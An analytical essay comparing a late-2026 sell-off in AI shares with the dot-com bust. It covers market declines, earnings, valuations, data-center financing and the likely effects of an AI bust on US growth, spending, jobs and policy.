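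The telecom bust grew out of a bad forecast. Companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing and Williams Communications raced to build fiber networks, and many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was really doubling about once a year. Over three years the difference is enormous:

- Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 2,000.
- Doubling once a year multiplies it by 8.

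Engineers also learned to send many more signals down each strand, so capacity grew even faster than the amount of cable. By 2002 only a few percent of the fiber was carrying traffic. Prices for network capacity had collapsed, and the builders couldn't pay their lenders. Williams, Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy that year. WorldCom had also committed fraud, recording billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments to make its profits look higher.

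### Was the first stage of the fall as large?

On 23 November Krugman wrote that the dot-com bust began with a fall "roughly comparable to what we've already experienced with AI", followed by a period of calm. He gave no figure for either fall, and the claim holds for some shares but not for the market as a whole.

The Nasdaq Composite fell about twice as far in the first stage of the dot-com bust as in the November 2026 sell-off. It was 34% below its record by 14 April 2000 and 37% below by 23 May, compared with 18% on 20 November 2026. It also had worse days in 2000, losing 9.67% on 14 April, according to Crossing Wall Street's *The Nasdaq Plunge 15 Years On* (2015). Its largest daily losses in the November sell-off were 5.5% on 5 November and, according to AP's *Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026), 5.3% on 20 November.

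This table compares the two declines at the same number of calendar days after each record. Day 30 in 2000 was a Sunday, so that row uses the Friday before.

| Days after the record | Date in 2000 | Nasdaq below record | Date in 2026 | Nasdaq below record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 March | 8.7% | 16 October | 5.3% |
| 30 | 7 April | 11.9% | 5 November | 11.9% |
| 38 | 17 April | 29.9% | 13 November | 8.9% |
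| 45 | 24 April | 31.0% | 20 November | 18.1% |
| 52 | 1 May | 21.6% | 27 November | 12.6% |
| 59 | 8 May | 27.3% | 4 December | 12.4% |

On 5 November, the chart of the sell-off exactly matched that of the dot-com bust, but eight days later the two declines were 21 percentage points apart. Such matches are easy to find in the early weeks of a decline and are a poor guide to the weeks that follow.

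Krugman's comparison works better for AI shares alone, which is probably what he meant, since his post opens with a chart of a Nasdaq index of AI stocks. Nvidia had lost more than 40% from its peak by 20 November, and the largest neoclouds had lost at least half. The Nasdaq of 2000 may also be closer to today's chip shares than to today's Nasdaq. According to monthly prices on StatMuse, the Nasdaq Composite rose only about 22% in the year before its October 2026 record. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was up 157% over a year when Krugman wrote about it in mid-2026. Chip shares had risen the way people remember the whole Nasdaq rising in 1999, so they had further to fall.

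### What the late-November rebound can tell investors

Krugman was right that there was a period of calm during the dot-com bust. The Nasdaq rose 35% from its low on 23 May 2000 to 17 July, regaining 59% of what it had lost. The S&P 500 recovered more of its loss and was within 0.5% of its record on 1 September. Many investors thought the worst was over, as Crossing Wall Street recalled. But by 20 December the Nasdaq was 54% below its peak.

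The 2026 rebound has been smaller so far, with the Nasdaq regaining 44% of its loss by 1 December. The index would have to climb to about 25,550 to match the rebound of summer 2000, and even a rebound of that size wouldn't rule out a second fall.

Large daily gains are not reassuring either. The Nasdaq 100 rose more than 6% on 23 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite's biggest ever daily gain, 14%, came on 3 January 2001, when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut interest rates, and the index then lost another 57%. On 8 May 2002, the index jumped 7.8% to 1,696 after good results from the network equipment maker Cisco, according to an investment newsletter by Zeal LLC. It fell 34% over the next five months.

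Past declines don't help much in predicting how long a new one will last either. When the Nasdaq entered a bear market in December 2018, Reuters noted that investors should expect another eight to nine months of losses if it resembled earlier bear markets, but the decline ended that same month. In March 2022 the index had bounced to 17.4% below its record, and optimists were hoping for a short, sharp fall like those of 1987 and 2020, according to AJ Bell's *NASDAQ tries to shake off bear market with big rally*. The index later fell to 36% below its record.

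A note from the broker Interactive Brokers suggests asking whether a rally comes from a real turning point or only from shares having fallen too fast. The lows it describes as fairly easy to recognize include August 1982, when the Fed relaxed its fight against inflation, and March 2020, when governments intervened on a huge scale. Nothing on that scale changed in late November 2026. Jensen Huang went back to work at Nvidia, but the Fed was still expected to raise rates on 9 December. It had also raised them in May 2000, about as long after that year's Nasdaq peak as 9 December was after the 2026 peak.

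If AI shares fall much further, the Fed might change course, as it did in 2001. Krugman's 2025 column on the lessons of the dot-com crash, "Warning: The Fed Can't Rescue AI", suggests that this wouldn't be enough. The rate cuts of 2001 are good evidence for this view. Lower interest rates can help a company survive, but they don't bring customers to an unused network.

### Did falling profits give investors any warning?

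The optimists' strongest historical argument is that earnings fell along with prices in six major busts since 1980, whereas analysts were still raising their earnings forecasts in November 2026. They take this as a sign that the sell-off looks milder than a bust.

The pattern is hard for an investor to use in November 2026, six or seven weeks after the peak, because earnings were still growing at that point in 2000. The yearly earnings of S&P 500 companies rose until about September 2000, six months after the Nasdaq peaked, and by the end of 2001 they had more than halved.

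Analysts were even slower to react. By the start of 2001 the Nasdaq had lost half its value, but their earnings forecasts for that year turned out to be more than 25% too high. An investor who waited for them to turn pessimistic would have sold far too late.

Cisco's sales fell suddenly in the dot-com bust. In the quarter that ended in January 2001, its revenue was 55% higher than a year earlier, although its shares had lost about half their value. In the next quarter its revenue fell 30%, because its telecom and internet customers ran out of money and stopped ordering. A supplier's sales can stay strong until its customers stop building, so Nvidia's doubled revenue in November 2026 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

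Rising earnings forecasts two months after a peak are about as likely in a bust as in a correction, so they are weak evidence either way. They will become stronger evidence against a bust if they last. By March 2001, a year after the peak, earnings had been falling for about two quarters. If analysts are still raising their forecasts in October 2027, and companies are meeting them, the comparison with 2000 will be much harder to defend.

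Even then, shareholders could have lost a lot of money. In 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about a third in a few months, although its companies' earnings rose that year and the next.

### Were the shares of 2000 more expensive?

The dot-com bubble was mainly a valuation bubble, in which prices run far ahead of profits. In July, Fortune (2026) contrasted this with a rarer earnings bubble, in which the profits themselves are inflated or can't last. Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, saw no valuation bubble in August but thought there might be an earnings bubble (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Wall Street's bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real*).

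At its peak in 2000, Cisco traded at more than 100 times its forecast earnings, while Nvidia traded at about 15 times in early October 2026. If investors decide that a share like Cisco is worth 20 times earnings instead of 100, it falls 80% even if profits stay the same. For a share at 15 times earnings to fall 80%, profits would have to drop by 70% even if investors also cut the multiple to 10.

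A repeat of the dot-com fall would require profits to collapse, not just investors' mood to change. That makes it less likely, but Cisco's sales are a reminder that it's possible. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Bear Case* (2026) used Cisco to warn that investors can be right about a company and still pay far too much for its shares. Cisco's revenue was real, but its shares fell 80% and didn't regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

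Shares also looked more expensive relative to government bonds in 2000 than in 2026. In 2000, the S&P 500's forward P/E was 24.4, so expected annual earnings were about 4.1% of share prices, while ten-year bonds paid about 6.4%. At the November 2026 low, expected earnings were 6.1% of share prices and bonds paid about 5%. Investors in 2000 accepted a lower return from shares because they expected very rapid growth, and share prices had further to fall when that growth didn't come.

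A lower P/E doesn't always mean a bubble is over. In March 2026, Higgins, an analyst at the research firm Capital Economics, told Fortune (2026) that, judged by valuation alone, there was an argument that the AI bubble had already burst. Technology companies' P/E had been falling since around October 2025. But the Nasdaq rose another 28% between the end of March and its October 2026 record, because expected profits grew even faster than prices.

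Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, published around the end of 2025, compares the two periods using the Shiller P/E (also called the CAPE), which is based on ten years of past earnings. According to Storm, the ratio had risen above 30 only six times since 1871. Two of the first five episodes ended in the crashes of 1929 and 2000, and the other three in falls of 20–33%. The sixth began in December 2023, and even at its November 2026 low the S&P 500 was more than 40% higher than it was then. By this measure a large fall is likely at some point, but usually not a repeat of 2000.

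### Who paid for the networks, and who used them?

Most telecom builders had no profitable older business to pay for their cable, so they depended on lenders from the start. The biggest AI builders still cover most of their spending from their own operations, but the neoclouds' finances are much closer to Global Crossing's.

Suppliers financed their customers in both booms. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent telecom start-ups the money to buy their products, then lost much of it when the start-ups failed. Storm sees the same pattern in AI, citing AMD, which gave OpenAI the right to buy 10% of AMD at a penny a share to win its business. This is a discount paid in shares, and it costs AMD's other shareholders more the better AMD does. Unlike with a loan, OpenAI doesn't have to repay it, so its failure wouldn't leave AMD with a bad debt.

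Telecom companies also swapped network capacity with one another and reported the swaps as sales, which made demand look higher than it was. Demand for AI is more solid, because customers are using and paying for the hyperscalers' new computing power. But much of that money comes from labs that still depend on investors.

Optimists sometimes take comfort from the fact that demand eventually caught up with the fiber laid during the dot-com boom. Croucher cited two publications by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond: a 2003 study of how telecom investment soared and many bankruptcies followed, and a 2025 article on how demand caught up. For example, if 3% of a network is in use and traffic doubles every year, the network is full after about five years.

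The original owners rarely lasted that long. The market valued Global Crossing at more than $40 billion at its peak, but a Singaporean company bought control of it out of bankruptcy for $250 million. Because they had paid so little and the old lenders had taken the loss, the new owners could make money while charging low prices, which benefited internet users for years.

This comfort carries over only partly to AI, because chips age much faster than cable. Suppose demand arrives five years late:

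- Cable that lasts 25 years still has 80% of its useful life left.
- If two-thirds of a data center's cost is computing equipment that lasts five years, and the rest lasts 20 years, only 25% of the original value is left.

Fiber networks also contained electronics that became obsolete, so the difference in durability between them and AI hardware is somewhat smaller than it seems. Still, the economist David McWilliams, whom Storm quotes, had reason to call AI hardware "digital lettuce". After an AI bust, the next owners would take over buildings, power connections and old chips, and would have to buy new chips to offer the latest computing power.

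### Did the public join in?

Small investors were much more excited in 1999 than in 2026. Hundreds of companies went public in the United States in 1999, and their shares rose by an average of about 70% on the first day. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day in November 2026 and fell the next day. Krugman remembers bars showing CNBC instead of sports during the dot-com boom, which fits these numbers.

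But people can lose money in a fall in technology shares even if they were never excited about AI. In late 2025, seven large technology companies made up about 37% of the S&P 500, according to Storm. Someone with $10,000 in an S&P 500 index fund therefore had about $3,700 in those seven, perhaps without choosing to buy any technology shares. Such savers may be slower to panic than the day traders of 2000, since many of them buy a little every month and rarely check their investments, but they would still bear the losses.

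### Which companies resemble those of 2000?

The comparison is closer for some AI companies than for others.

| AI companies | Closest counterpart in 2000 | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds | Telecom builders such as Global Crossing | Heavy debt and no older business to repay it | Their chips lose value faster than cable did |
| Nvidia | Cisco | Sales that depend on customers continuing to build | A far lower price relative to profits |
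| AI labs | Young internet companies such as Amazon | Large losses and a need for investors' money | Revenue already in the tens of billions of dollars |
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft | Very profitable older businesses | They are paying for most of the construction themselves |

Even companies that survived the dot-com bust lost their shareholders a lot of money. Amazon's shares fell more than 90% before it became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Microsoft stayed highly profitable but still lost more than 60% of its value in 2000, largely because investors had been paying over 60 times its earnings. Today's hyperscalers trade at much lower multiples of earnings, and they could survive a long period of disappointing AI revenue.

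## Would an AI bust cause a recession?

A mild AI bust would probably slow the US economy without shrinking it. A bust on the scale that Baker expects would very likely cause a recession, a broad fall in output and employment that lasts more than a few months.

In early November, Baker named three ways a bust could hurt the wider economy. Companies would build far fewer data centers, shareholders who had lost money would spend less, and the circular financing behind the boom would collapse, which could make credit scarcer for companies outside the AI industry. Shareholders' losses probably matter more than canceled construction, because foreign factories make most of the equipment in American data centers.

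### How much growth comes from building data centers?

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributed the upward revision from 3.4% partly to AI investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that, by the first estimate, spending on computers and related equipment rose at a 37.4% rate.

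Much of that money went abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians count a new chip as investment and then subtract it if it was imported. When Amazon spends $100 on a Taiwanese chip, investment and imports both rise by $100 and US GDP stays the same. Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, found that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted (Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026)).

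When statisticians calculate GDP, they subtract imports of AI equipment only to cancel purchases they have already counted as investment. The Russian newspaper Kommersant was therefore misleading when it reported an estimate that these imports took 1.5 percentage points off growth and concluded that AI was holding the US economy back. Buyers also brought in some of the equipment early to beat tariffs due on 4 December.

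Chinn's comparison leaves out data center construction, which employs American workers. Furman estimated that about 75% of data center investment is spent on imports and that the boom adds 0.6–0.7 percentage points to US growth, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026). Bernstein said Zandi put the contribution at 0.7 points. In an economy growing by 2.5% a year, 0.7 points is a little over a quarter of all growth, well below the 40% that The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* cited in September 2025.

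Furman's import share gives a rough idea of what the economy would lose if construction stopped:

- Five hyperscalers are investing about $800 billion this year, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate.
- If 75% of it goes on imports, $200 billion pays for American work and materials.
- That is 0.6% of a $32 trillion economy, so halving construction would cost about 0.3%.

If imports were only half of the total, a complete stop would reduce GDP by 1.25%. The estimate also doesn't account for neoclouds, which would raise it, or for the data centers that hyperscalers build abroad, which would lower it.

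Other builders might replace some of the lost construction. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, described businesses that couldn't find construction workers, and noted that investment in structures other than data centers had been falling since the start of 2025. If AI companies stopped building, those workers could move to other projects. But new projects take time to plan, so employment would probably fall first.

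### How much less would shareholders spend?

People tend to spend more when their shares rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. Krugman, Bernstein and Furman agreed that this was the main way a bust would hurt the United States.

Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses a standard estimate that people cut spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of stock market wealth they lose. Bigot and Espic put the figure at 2.7 cents in a 2026 study published by the French central bank, as Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reported.

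The Economist's best-known calculation implies a higher figure. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand* estimated that a fall comparable to the dot-com bust would cut American households' net worth by 8% and their spending by 1.6% of GDP, enough to push the country into a recession. The article describes the longest US government shutdown as just ending, which dates it to mid-November 2025. It was therefore a forecast made about a year before the sell-off. Household net worth was then about $175 trillion and GDP about $30 trillion:

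- 8% of $175 trillion is a loss of $14 trillion.
- 1.6% of $30 trillion is $480 billion less spending.
- $480 billion ÷ $14 trillion = about 3.4 cents per dollar.

The table applies all three rates to today's $32 trillion economy. The Economist puts foreign holdings of US shares at $18 trillion, roughly a quarter of the total, so the first, second and fourth rows include only three-quarters of the fall in the market's value.

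| Loss to American shareholders | Lost spending at 2 cents per dollar | At 2.7 cents | At 3.4 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion (record to 4 December) | 0.3% of GDP | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| $7 trillion (record to 20 November) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| $14 trillion (The Economist's dot-com-sized fall) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| $30 trillion (Baker's halving of share prices) | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The Economist's estimate of the loss is less than half of Baker's. It assumed a smaller fall in share prices, of 38%, which is the drop needed to cut household wealth by 8% when stocks make up 21% of it. It also started from lower share prices and appears to have counted fewer of the shares that Americans own through pension funds.

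None of the losses so far would be enough to cause a recession through lower spending alone. Chinn reached the same conclusion on 6 November about a $3 trillion loss, because consumer spending had grown 2.5% over the previous year. Bivens thought even a $10 trillion loss probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession, but he wasn't sure the economy would be healthy.

Growth could also slow if share prices merely stopped rising. Bigot and Espic attributed about half of the 2% growth in consumer spending in 2025 to stock market gains. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so a flat market could eventually take around 0.7 percentage points off GDP growth, as much as Furman's estimate for the whole boom.

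Wage growth would do little to replace those gains. Baker calculated that total wages rose 0.6% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while consumer spending grew at a 3.8% annual rate in that quarter. He inferred that richer households were spending their stock gains, which seems likely, although people were also saving less.

### Would tighter credit make it worse?

The third route, tighter credit, is the hardest to measure. If lenders refuse to finance a neocloud's next data center, the lost construction is already included in the first route. Tighter credit adds to the damage only when it reaches other borrowers, such as when a fund that lost money on AI loans stops lending to a trucking company.

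Home building and business investment outside AI together make up roughly 15% of GDP. If tighter credit cut this spending by 5%, for example, GDP would fall by about 0.75%. The cut in 2009 was several times larger than 5%.

In an October 2025 interview carried by KEDM (2025), Bernstein said that unemployment rose by a couple of points after the internet bubble burst, but by more than five points after the housing bust, which shut down credit markets around the world. The two busts also differed in the kind of wealth lost. Bivens notes that half of the wealth lost in the 2008 crisis was in housing, and that people cut their spending at least twice as much for each dollar of housing wealth they lose as they do for other wealth.

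The Economist thought in 2025 that an AI bust was unlikely to cause a broad financial crisis, because companies were paying for most of the boom with profits and shareholders' money. Companies have since borrowed more, which makes that argument less reassuring, though corporate credit spreads were still low overall in late October.

If construction halved, American shareholders lost $14 trillion and credit tightened as in the example, the three routes would together reduce GDP by about 2–2.5%, enough to cancel most or all of a year's growth at 2.5%. Workers who lost their jobs would also spend less, so a recession would be likely. Without the credit squeeze, the reduction would be 1.2–1.8%, and the economy might keep growing slowly.

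### Krugman's forecast of a slow recovery

On 8 November Krugman wrote that a burst AI bubble would "almost surely cause a recession". He was very unsure how deep it would be but expected it to be worse than the one after the 1990s technology boom. He thought unemployment would stay high for several years even if the recession was short and shallow.

Krugman's forecast that an AI bust would "almost surely" cause a recession is too strong if only share prices fall. Furman pointed out that stock market busts alone rarely cause recessions, and the crash of 1987 didn't. But Krugman had in mind a collapse in construction as well as share prices, as in 2001, and his forecast is much easier to defend in that case.

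It is less clear whether a bust would be worse than the one in 2001. Stocks' share of household wealth was about a quarter higher in late 2025 than at the dot-com peak, according to The Economist, so the same percentage fall would do more damage. But US factories made more of the equipment for the 1990s boom than they do for this one, and Krugman himself noted that Taiwan and South Korea would feel most of a drop in data center spending.

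His prediction of a slow recovery has more historical support. The 2001 recession ended that November, but unemployment kept rising until June 2003, when it reached 6.3%. When the Fed causes a recession by raising rates, people put off buying houses and cars, and buy them once rates fall again. After a bubble, companies already have more buildings and equipment than they need, so cheaper loans give them little reason to build.

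Furman's greatest fear is that companies might use a recession to replace workers with AI and then not rehire them. "That terrifies me," he said. It could make the next recovery even slower. An AI bust could therefore hurt the companies that build the technology but speed up its use elsewhere, especially if cheap models remain available. Lower labor costs would help employers' profits, but the people who lost their jobs would have less to spend.

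### Were there signs of a recession in October and November?

Yardeni called fear of a recession "a plausible concern" on 25 November but still expected none. Third-quarter growth supports him.

The Atlanta Fed's running estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was also a healthy 2.9% as of 25 November. But growth in spending by American consumers and businesses was slowing, from 5.8% in the third quarter to an estimated 2.9% in the fourth, according to *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026).

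Consumers had already become more cautious in October. Their incomes rose 0.7%, but their spending didn't grow after inflation, and they saved 4.1% of their income, up from 3.6% in September. This fits a wealth effect, in which people spend less when their investments lose value, but AI shares had only just begun to fall, and one month of weak spending could easily have another cause.

The November jobs report was worse. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, though unemployment dipped to 4%, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also lowered its job figures for September and October by 78,000, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported.

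| Month in 2026 | Change in jobs, first published in an earlier report | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| September | +60,000 | +3,000 |
| October | +165,000 | +144,000 |
| November | – | −6,000 |

Hiring averaged only 47,000 jobs a month over the three months, based on the revisions in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Hourly pay rose 3% over the year to November, less than the 3.8% inflation recorded in October, so the typical hour's pay probably bought less than it had a year earlier.

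The sell-off probably explains little of the weak hiring. The government counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, before the market's worst week, and September's near-zero figure predates the first fall in AI shares. CBS News pointed to high interest rates and inflation. Still, weak hiring leaves the economy less able to absorb a bust than third-quarter growth suggests.

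### What could the Fed and Congress do?

The Fed normally fights a recession by cutting interest rates. In 2001, when inflation was below 3%, it cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. In October 2026, inflation was 3.8% by the Fed's preferred measure, up from 3.6% in September and above its 2% target. Excluding food and energy, inflation was 3.3% and also rising.

The Fed could still cut rates, but that might keep inflation high. If it waited for inflation to fall first, the cuts would come late, and they take many months to have their full effect. In November 2025 The Economist had assumed the Fed would have room to lower rates. A year later, investors expected the Fed to raise rates on 9 December, and Brown thought the strong growth figures gave it more freedom to do so.

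A bust would ease part of this problem by reducing inflation. Prices of computers and related equipment were rising at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter, according to Baker, and would probably fall if AI companies stopped buying. Rate cuts could also help home building, which has shrunk in six of the last seven quarters. The recovery could therefore be faster than Krugman expects, although Baker also notes that more homes are standing empty.

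Congress could cut taxes or send people money. Replacing lost spending worth 2% of GDP would take about $640 billion, if people spent all of it. Bernstein noted that the federal deficit was already above 6% of GDP, so this would raise it to more than 8%, before counting tax revenue lost in a recession. Investors might then demand higher interest on government bonds, which would work against the Fed's rate cuts.

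Krugman thought that if a bust came within two years, there would be no such plan, because the White House and Congress wouldn't agree on one. Furman was less sure. He said Trump had acted aggressively during the Covid pandemic and might want to sign stimulus checks again. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, might find it hard to vote against sending money to people who have lost their jobs.

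Baker's view that a later bust would do more damage is consistent with the wealth effect. If share prices rose another 20% from their October record and then fell to the same low point, American shareholders would lose about $11 trillion more. If they cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by an extra 0.9% or so of GDP. Companies would also have borrowed more and trained more people for construction jobs that would soon disappear.

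But a delay could also help the Fed. If inflation fell to 2% before the bust, the Fed could cut rates immediately. And if AI revenue caught up with spending in the meantime, there might be no bust.
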